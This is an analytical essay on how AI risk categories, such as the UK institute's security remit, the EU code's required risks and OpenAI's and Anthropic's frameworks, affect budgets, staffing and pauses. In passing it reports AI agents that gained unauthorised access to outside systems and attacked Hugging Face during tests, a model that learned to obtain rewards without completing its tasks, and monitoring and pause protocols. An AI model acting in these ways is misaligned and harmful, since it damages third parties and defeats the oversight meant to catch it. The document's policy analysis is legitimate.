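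Under the old name, a research director could have reached the same priorities by applying the Institute's published criteria. The Institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to help. Bias in hiring is widespread, but it fits the last two criteria less well because a fairly simple model can produce it and universities can study it without secret information.

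The effect of the label itself is therefore hard to judge. Kyle announced the name, the exclusion and the criminal misuse team together, so none can be treated as the cause of the others. He also cited a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Labour had replaced the Conservative government that founded the Institute, and in the same week as the renaming Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Any of these developments could have led ministers to prefer both the word "security" and the criminal misuse team.

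### The budget before and after the incidents of 2026

The Institute was already adding staff before it was renamed. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, more than 30 by May, and over 100 according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. By then it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

For comparison, ten officials were running the government's central register of AI risks in February 2024, according to Bhatti's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They belonged to a group of roughly 200 officials that included the Institute and the department's AI policy staff. Staff elsewhere in government might take up an excluded risk, but they also have many other duties.

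The Institute's planned funding did not initially rise after it took the security label. In its research budgets, DSIT (2025) gave the Institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26, which began a few weeks after the renaming, and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. DSIT said the money was meant to maintain current operations. These plans do not include the years before the renaming, so they cannot show whether the new name protected the Institute from a larger cut.

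Grants give another view of its priorities. In October 2024, still as the Safety Institute, it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic AI safety". The scheme survived the renaming, and the AI Security Institute announced 20 recipients in April 2025. They can have received at most £4 million between them:

20 × £200,000 = £4 million.

By February 2026 the Institute's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, had £27 million from a coalition of backers and had chosen 60 projects. Some of that money came from partners, so the comparison shows which subject attracted more funding, but not how the Institute divided its own budget.

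The large increase came in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the Institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. This equals half the £240 million planned for the four years to 2029–30. The Treasury did not say over what period the Institute would receive the money. Spread evenly over the last three of those years, it would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

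New evidence of danger had emerged in the 20 months before this announcement, while the Institute's name had stayed the same. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the new money to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Institute had also disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than the name, were the main reason for the increase.

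The label may still have affected which body received the money. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, called national security the first duty of any government in his Budget speech, then announced the £120 million. An institute with "security" in its name and remit was an obvious recipient. But the Treasury also created new bodies, including a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control. Ministers were evidently willing to fund this work under other names.

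The wider package followed a similar pattern. The four measures that the Treasury listed under "AI Security" totalled £415 million (165 + 120 + 60 + 70). It listed £10 million a year, plus £23 million over three years, for research on how AI is changing jobs and the economy. No measure was specifically for bias or discrimination, although AI assurance was one purpose of a £60 million procurement scheme.

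The assurance in Kyle's letter that his own department would deal with bias has become harder to check. In July 2026 the UK government announced it would redistribute DSIT's functions. Its *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the Institute to the Cabinet Office and work on misinformation to the culture department, but did not mention bias in AI systems or the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Another department may well have inherited them, but anyone checking whether the government has kept to the letter would first have to find out which one.

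The minister's exclusion of discrimination from the AI Security Institute's work could be reversed without renaming the Institute again. The Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI, which is broad enough to include discrimination. Ministers' letters and the Institute's own research plans set the narrower limits.

### The American institute

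The US government also dropped the word "safety" in 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British name now suggests protection from enemies, and the American one industrial standards and growth.

In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They continued joint testing after both had removed "safety" from their names. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published a joint assessment with CAISI that compared the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with those of leading American models. That choice of model and subject fits a concern with national competition and security.

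Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year and the UK institute's at about £66 million, though the UK figure is for the previous financial year. Even the planned £60 million is several times CAISI's budget. Both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name within a few months of each other, so the renaming cannot explain the gap.

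### Discrimination in the EU code

Unlike a remit, which governs an agency's own work, a legal definition can require many people outside government to act. The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, but it defines systemic risk broadly. The EU therefore brought together close to 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society to draft a code of practice specifying what companies should do. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance in their own way.

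The first draft, from late 2024, listed six categories of systemic risk. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), the company's response to the draft, describes them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated use of AI in research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination at scale. A second tier listed further risks for companies to consider.

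The third draft, in March 2025, changed the second tier of risks from "additional" to "optional" and moved discrimination into it from the required list, according to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). Four risks stayed on the required list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

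The EU's drafters left companies to decide whether to assess the harms on the long optional list as systemic risks. Some were very severe, such as major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and instability of the financial system. The list also covered discrimination, privacy, harm to democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The British government treated this last harm as a core security problem, and had just used it as an example of why its institute should concentrate on security. The label on a remit or a list is thus a poor guide to which harms it covers.

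Putting a risk on the required list created work for companies. For each such risk, the third draft required a company to define severity levels, including one it would not accept, and to have a process for deciding not to release a model. It also required outside assessors, but they had to examine only the risks the company had identified, so nobody in this process had to look for discrimination if the company left it out.

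### The drafters' reasons and the objections

The drafters acknowledged that the optional risks were serious. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes their explanation that other laws could address these risks better, including the AI Act's own rules for finished AI systems and the EU's laws on data protection, digital services and digital markets. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters also reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer never hears about, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of rights.

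The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation, reviewed EU digital laws for gaps. The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, such as a finished recruitment tool, and not to the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Data protection law is relevant to many models, but regulators were still deciding case by case when it applied.

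The division of labour between model developers and their customers also worked less well than the drafters suggested. Under the third draft, developers had to document their measures for detecting biases in training data, but did not have to share that information with the companies that built on their models. A small firm that sells recruitment software could therefore be responsible for a bias whose source it could not examine. CDT's argument is strongest in such cases and weaker where the customer causes the problem, for instance by training the software on its own past hiring decisions, which the model's developer may never see.

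Another dispute concerned the meaning of "systemic". The drafters limited the required risks to those that arise from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act partly supports this, since its definition ties systemic risk to such capabilities. But CDT points out that a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. The Act's lead negotiators sided with the critics in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission. According to a summary by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators argued that systemic risks can result simply from large numbers of people using a model.

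CDT also used the drafters' own definition in its response, citing research that found larger language models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they became better at understanding the dialect. If prejudice can increase with scale, some discrimination may depend on the kind of capability the definition describes. The finding supports assessing discrimination, but it covers only one dialect and one kind of prejudice, so it does not show that all biases get worse as models improve.

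The article by Laura Lazaro Cabrera and Laura Caroli does not independently confirm CDT's analysis or the negotiators' letter, because Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office and Caroli helped write the Act as a parliamentary staff member. But Caroli's experience makes her a well-informed witness to what Parliament thought it had agreed.

The drafters may have had another motive. At a workshop on the third draft, one participant spoke of reducing the burden on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw the change as a sign that the drafting process was giving way to corporate interests. If they are right, the drafters used a narrow reading of "systemic" to justify in law a decision that was about companies' costs, and they would have needed another justification if the risks had been labelled differently.

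### The final code

The EU published the final code in July 2025. It keeps the four required risks, but companies must also compile a list of other risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". Gilbert + Tobin call this an attempt to split the difference. Among the factors a company has to consider are:

- whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities and reach
- whether its social or economic impact would be significant
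- whether it could spread through products built on the model
- whether it could materialise faster than anyone could respond
- whether the damage would be hard or impossible to reverse

A company can bring discrimination back into its assessment if it concludes that the risk is systemic. This provision is stronger than an optional list of risks to consider, but weaker than the first draft, under which nobody had to argue for including discrimination. A compliance officer who wants to hire two discrimination specialists must first persuade colleagues that the risk is systemic, while the officer responsible for cyber offence can cite the code.

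### A large harm made of small ones

Legal definitions differ most in how they treat a harm that is enormous in total but minor in each case. Suppose that 20 insurers use the same general-purpose model to assess claims, and that it treats letters written in a particular dialect as slightly less credible. Over three years it recommends an average of $300 too little on five million claims:

5,000,000 × $300 = $1.5 billion.

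The underpayments total more than the $1 billion threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and each underpayment is a small, separate incident. An underpaid claim is probably not property damage either, and the harm does not involve any of the causes that the law specifies. The harm is therefore outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and a duty to assess such risk does not cover it.

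The harm is not one of the four required risks under the EU code, but several of the factors apply. It grows with the model's reach, spreads through the insurers' products and has a significant economic impact. However, it builds up slowly, and the insurers could repay much of the money if somebody found the error. The developer might also argue that an older, less capable model would have made the same mistake, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The code requires the developer to consider whether the risk belongs on its list. A careful developer would probably add it, but a reluctant one could use these arguments to justify leaving it off.

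Now suppose that an AI system, with nobody supervising it, breaks into a payment network and steals the same $1.5 billion in one night.

| Where the question arises | Underpaid claims over three years | Theft in one night |
|---|---|---|
| California's definition of catastrophic risk | Outside | Inside, if the loss counts as property damage |
| EU code | Assessed if the company identifies it as systemic | Assessed as cyber offence |
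| UK institute's remit | Outside, as bias | Inside, though the Institute cannot compel a company to act |

The losses are equal, but a company's lawyers would have far more reason to ask for staff to prevent the theft. There are some good reasons for the difference. A sudden theft could bring down a bank before anyone reacted, while regulators have years to notice a pattern in insurance claims. The insurers may also be breaking discrimination law, whatever these definitions say. But somebody has to look for the pattern, and each claimant sees only one disappointing payment, each insurer sees only its own customers, and the developer may be the only company able to test the model that the insurers share.

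A single-incident rule is also ambiguous when many small acts have a common cause. If an AI system defrauded 200,000 people of $6,000 each over a month, the losses would total $1.2 billion. A prosecutor might count the whole campaign as one incident, while the developer might count 200,000. Whether the losses met the threshold would depend on how a court defined an incident.

### Duties on paper and spending in practice

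A duty to assess a risk changes a company's spending only if the company would otherwise have done less. For example, a developer might have 40 people testing for the code's four required risks and nobody testing for discrimination. The final code might require some extra documentation and an outside evaluation, but the developer could keep the same 40 people on the same work. If discrimination had stayed on the required list, it might have had to hire six more people. In that case, the drafters' change would have prevented six hires, and no budget would show it.

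The effect would be smaller if the developer already had six people working on fairness in another department. The developer might move them to the compliance team and report new spending on systemic risk without hiring anyone, much as a foundation can rename grants it was already making.

The code may have mostly confirmed companies' existing priorities. Several large developers had already published safety plans that concentrated on the topics in the first draft, and Hugging Face reasoned that those topics would be the easiest to include because the drafters needed companies' agreement. If so, companies' spending shaped the list of risks in the code. The code would then have added least for the risks companies were already addressing, and a firm duty on discrimination might have added more.

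Hugging Face thought discrimination at scale had better evidence behind it than loss of control, but doubted that anyone could measure it properly in a model without knowing how people would use it. Instead of the duty in the first draft, it wanted companies to release more information so that independent researchers could study such harms in context. It predicted that work on remote dangers would leave too few resources for risks with stronger evidence, and that large developers would absorb the costs more easily than small ones. Both predictions are plausible, but Hugging Face gave no staffing or spending figures to support them, and it had an interest in lighter requirements because it hosted many small developers.

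Business lobbying shows that companies expected the rules to be expensive, but it doesn't show which risks would account for the expense. Shortly before the final code appeared, 46 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year delay, which the European Commission refused. The companies complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex regulation.

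The final code creates some recurring work. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a company must assess each systemic risk before release, obtain an independent evaluation in most cases, monitor the model afterwards and review its whole safety framework at least once a year. Staff therefore have a reason to ask for money every year for each risk on the list. But the company decides much of the scale of that work, because it sets in advance the criteria for how much risk it will accept. Two companies with the same four risks on their lists could employ very different numbers of people to assess them.

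## How AI companies turn risk categories into staff, computing power and delay

OpenAI published rules for its own models in December 2023, before California's law or the EU code existed. In rules of this kind, a company names a danger, states how capable a model must be before the danger becomes serious, and commits to an expensive response at that point. Naming a danger in such a rule could affect budgets far more than naming it in a speech, because the company chooses its response before it knows which product the rule will delay. But the company judges whether its model has reached the threshold, and it can rewrite the rule.

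### From a tracked category to a duty

The current version of these rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower, at more than 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size.

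OpenAI makes a capability a *tracked category*, which it measures for every major release, only if the potential harm is severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. There must also be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, a way to measure the capability, and an outcome that nobody could have achieved with the tools available in 2021. The $1.5 billion of underpaid insurance claims in the earlier example would not qualify, because the sum is too small and the insurers could repay it.

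OpenAI currently tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. It accepts that nuclear and radiological weapons could pose risks of severe harm, but it moved them to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Even a large danger can therefore be left off the tracked list because it is hard to test.

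Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

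OpenAI begins with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals. If the results are unclear, it can commission slower and more expensive work, such as tests by outside experts or laboratory studies. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different departments. The group recommends what to do, top leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

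A High rating requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before release and stronger security during development. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, even for a model OpenAI never plans to sell, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt could be short, since specifying these measures is much faster than building them. A separate clause still requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

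The first model to cross a threshold probably accounts for most of the extra staff time, computing power and delay. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so later releases may need few new ones. Competition could also reduce these demands. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

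### How persuasion left the list and returned through the law

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). At the same time, OpenAI abolished the low and medium ratings, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Dropping persuasion therefore probably saved little beyond the cost of the tests. The larger effect was that a more persuasive model could no longer be rated High for persuasion and delayed as a result.

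OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Two months before this announcement, OpenAI (2025) had assigned potential catastrophic risks to a preparedness team, while platform safety teams wrote usage policies and monitored how people used its products. The change thus moved responsibility for persuasion from staff who test a model before release towards staff who monitor its use afterwards.

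The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument entirely unconvincing. He pointed to the first version's Critical threshold, which described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief. A government that controlled such a model could plausibly cause severe harm. OpenAI's reasoning is easier to accept for the models it had in 2025 than for the kind described in its earlier threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), was happy overall that the company had updated the framework, but accused it of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use).

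OpenAI put persuasion back into its official documents a year later because of the law. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complied with new rules, including California's law and the EU code. Harmful manipulation is one of the EU code's four required risks, so the framework includes it, with election interference and influence operations as examples. The framework also adopts California's much lower threshold for harm.

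OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The law put manipulation back on a list of risk categories, but without tiers OpenAI cannot use a test score to determine that a model has become too persuasive to release. Some staff are presumably now developing the missing tiers, which would be a real effect of the law, but a small one compared with delaying a product.

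### What delayed GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any risk category, in this case cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the rating at the end of a summer in which it had also discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Astra was not involved in the attack. The table shows what OpenAI stopped or restricted, and why.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
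|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the incident | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
| Over the following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release | Mainly the incident; one account also cites Astra's capabilities |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra might be Critical |
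| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and planned to limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group at first | The Critical threshold |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Pausing it directly delays the next model, so the pause was a more serious step than adding a warning to a product.

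The pauses came before the formal rating, so the rating cannot have caused them. OpenAI announced the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release the same day. But the threshold had already begun to influence decisions on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI meant the framework to work this way, with staff starting on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the final decision.

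The monitoring rules help separate the threshold's effect from the incident's. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol High, not Critical, so the Critical threshold does not explain that requirement, but the incident could easily explain it. After 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools, and this extra monitoring is a reasonable estimate of what the threshold added.

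The estimate is rough because the two causes may have reinforced each other. Executives who had just dealt with a real attack may have been more willing to enforce a rule about hypothetical ones. OpenAI also said that rapid progress in its internal research had added urgency. The incident seems the more likely cause of the two-week pause, since *Path to Astra* places the pause after it and says the purpose was to harden the company's training infrastructure.

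OpenAI estimated that monitoring inference, the work of running a model to produce output, used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference itself. Monitoring also requires staff to be on call. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

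The pauses also changed which research got computing resources first. Many research workloads could not restart until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work before the rest. It wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no dollar figure.

It is harder to tell how far OpenAI followed its own rule. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, which the framework allows once the company has specified adequate standards. But in 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August 2026 it still described a revision as future work. Its staff were therefore working out some of the new requirements when the company already had a model that might be Critical.

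### The Superalignment pledge of 2023

OpenAI had not always given its safety researchers priority. In July 2023, five weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement, the company announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over four years.

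The team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the promised 20%, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, for example, the pledge would amount to 20 units, or 5 a year at an even pace. If OpenAI's total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 units would be only 2% of it. The company might also have intended to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year.

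About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had received nothing close to the promised amount. Its regular allocation came from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra processors between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The newsletter Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation published in 2026, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that share refers to the computing power secured by July 2023, it is less than half of what the team would have received in the first year if OpenAI had delivered the promised amount at an even pace.

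Those figures do not prove that OpenAI had already broken its promise, because it could have planned to deliver most of the computing power late in the four years. But it disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year into that period. OpenAI later described the 20% as a commitment to AI safety in general. The original announcement partly supports this description, because it promised the computing power to the *problem* of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute. Even on that reading, researchers on the team that OpenAI called its main bet should not have been struggling to get processors.

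Several things could explain the shortage. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. According to Kahn's sources, after Altman returned the team no longer had Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the boardroom conflict may have made it worse but did not cause it. Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This suggests that commercial competition played a part, though Leike may not be impartial because he had lost the dispute he was describing.

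The extinction warning seems to have influenced the announcement and the team's purpose. How many jobs it created is less clear, because some of the team came from an earlier alignment team and other departments. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, and some critics claim that such warnings attract investors, so OpenAI could benefit from publicising the pledge whether or not it fulfilled it. OpenAI set up a new unit for an enormous threat without changing where most of its computing power went, which is close to what Gilbert called resource rigidity. The contrast with 2026 does not show that a cyber label is more powerful than an extinction label, because the pledge had no threshold, no schedule and no test that would make another team wait if the processors failed to arrive.

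OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, and more safety researchers left. Fortune (2024) named eight further departures by August, including co-founder John Schulman. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said OpenAI's future approach to safety would rely on rigorous testing and learning from evidence. When the New Yorker later asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Yet in August 2026 OpenAI described alignment as a long-standing core of its research, so some of this work had probably continued under another name.

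### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its security drive

In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company made the change when it rewrote its scaling policy, which links its models' capabilities to safety measures. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition is an especially plausible cause of the change because the new condition depends on a rival's position.

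The rewritten policy relies more on published goals and regular reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy, and warns that many will require large efforts across the company. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Goals and reports take staff time, and missing a public goal would be embarrassing, but both are weaker constraints than a promise to stop.

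Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its work six months later, after it found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still awaited human review.

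These pauses were much narrower than a halt to model development, but they reversed part of Anthropic's public position. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had previously argued that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The incidents most likely prompted the change, since Anthropic said it used the time to fix the weaknesses they had exposed. OpenAI was also slowing some of its training that summer, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic now says it wants a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

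The same post disclosed that Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The transfers started in April (Fortune, 2026), before the incidents became public at the end of July. Because Axios reported the move alongside the pauses, a study of how incidents affect staffing would wrongly attribute the whole transfer to the incidents if it missed the April date.

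Anthropic said its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its employees were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company had commercial reasons to protect its models and customers' data, so it might have done much of this even if it had no category for catastrophic risk. The drive also fits König and colleagues' finding that managers commit resources when they expect a loss and think they can do something about it.

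The transfer was temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers had spent three months on the drive, their combined effort would have been

150 × 3 ÷ 12 = 37.5 person-years,

about as much as 38 engineers employed for one year. Anthropic has not published the actual figure, and a headline number of 150 could suggest a much larger permanent change.

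The drive covered many of the company's own systems but missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. The label "security" may have contributed. The Roadmap defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of Anthropic's models, which directs attention to attackers and the company's own defences. In the July incidents, the danger came from the models, and the systems at risk belonged to other people. If the definition had included those people, Anthropic might have sent some of the engineers to check outside test environments. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Anthropic was also spending time on harm by its own models, which it treated as a separate alignment problem.

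In February the company had discarded three days of training for an early version of Mythos after finding that the model was learning to obtain rewards without properly completing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Both steps came before the summer's incidents. In these cases, staff had noticed something wrong with the training itself, and the company does not seem to have needed a public label or law to make it act.

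### What company researchers publish

The pauses and transfers involve only two companies over a few months, but publications cover more companies over a longer period. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It found that corporate research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, had declined. It also found large gaps in research on misinformation, on persuasive and addictive features, and on AI in medicine and finance.

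The pattern matches what company frameworks require. Staff must be able to test for a threshold before release, so a researcher who develops a better test helps to decide whether a product can launch. The procedure has no equivalent role for a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives some patients worse advice after six months of use. But the study cannot show that the frameworks caused the shift, because the technology also changed over those years and researchers may have moved towards questions that newer models made it possible to study.

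Publications reflect some kinds of work better than others. A new alignment method makes a good paper, and a company may want other developers to use it. Evidence that its product discriminates against customers could lead to a lawsuit, so managers have a reason to keep it private. Much of the work on harms in use consists of enforcing rules, investigating accounts and answering complaints, which rarely produces papers. When OpenAI began handling persuasion through usage policy instead of testing, for instance, published research on the subject could have fallen even if just as many people were working on it.

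Staff numbers would be a better measure, but the available ones cover only particular groups, such as the 25 members of the Superalignment team and the 150 engineers Anthropic transferred for a few months. Neither figure comes with a count of the people working on bias, fraud or users' privacy at the same company at the time. Without that count, nobody can tell whether the additional safety staff came from work on present harms, from product development or from outside the company.

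## How the labels divide researchers

University researchers are freer than company researchers to choose their subjects, but they still need jobs, co-authors and conferences that accept their papers. How a field is defined affects all three. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members read, who works with whom, how they judge research, and whom politicians consult as experts. The effects are stronger where conferences, departments and funders follow the same boundaries, as grant-makers with catastrophic-risk programmes do.

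Suppose a computer science department advertises a post in AI safety. One researcher studies whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Another studies why a medical chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write in a second language. Both want to prevent harm from AI, but if the hiring committee takes AI safety to mean preventing catastrophe, the second researcher may not apply, or may apply and not get an interview.

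### Two definitions of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Under a narrower definition, the field is concerned especially or only with catastrophic risks from future systems. Official descriptions tend to be broad. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda, addresses "unintended and harmful behavior" and does not require the harm to be catastrophic.

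One argument for the broad definition is that the same methods often serve both kinds of work. Developers can search a model's training data for hateful text and for instructions on making weapons, and testers can try to get a model to produce either. Another argument is that people should judge a project by the harm it would prevent, regardless of which community it comes from.

The case for the narrower definition starts with how much is at stake. Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligent AI could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so research on controlling it has to come before the systems are built. Defenders of the narrower definition could also argue that a field covering everything might drift towards the problems that are easiest to measure, since present harms have victims, data and often laws, while a future catastrophe has none of these.

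The broad definition still lets researchers give more weight to severe harms when they judge a project's merits. But comparing projects on their merits also requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is and how much each project would reduce that likelihood, and researchers disagree enormously about both. A narrow definition lets a group work without settling that disagreement every time it hires. This is a good reason for a particular team to have a narrow mission, but a weaker reason for it to claim the name of the whole field.

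### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on general AI and machine learning, five on language technology, and three on ethics, fairness or security. They compiled 114 keywords for AI safety and 102 for AI ethics, and nearly 12,000 papers matched at least one. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about other topics, which left 6,442.

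Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched, divided by its total keyword matches. A paper with a score of 1 was pure safety, one with a score of 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. The researchers scored authors the same way, using all their papers, and excluded anyone with only one paper from the author network.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
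|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. This looks like a mistake, because an average cannot be higher than both of the numbers that go into it. But the overall figure is not an average. For every 100 collaborations between the communities, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

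Safety: 277 ÷ (277 + 100) = 73.5%

Ethics: 214 ÷ (214 + 100) = 68.2%

Overall: (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

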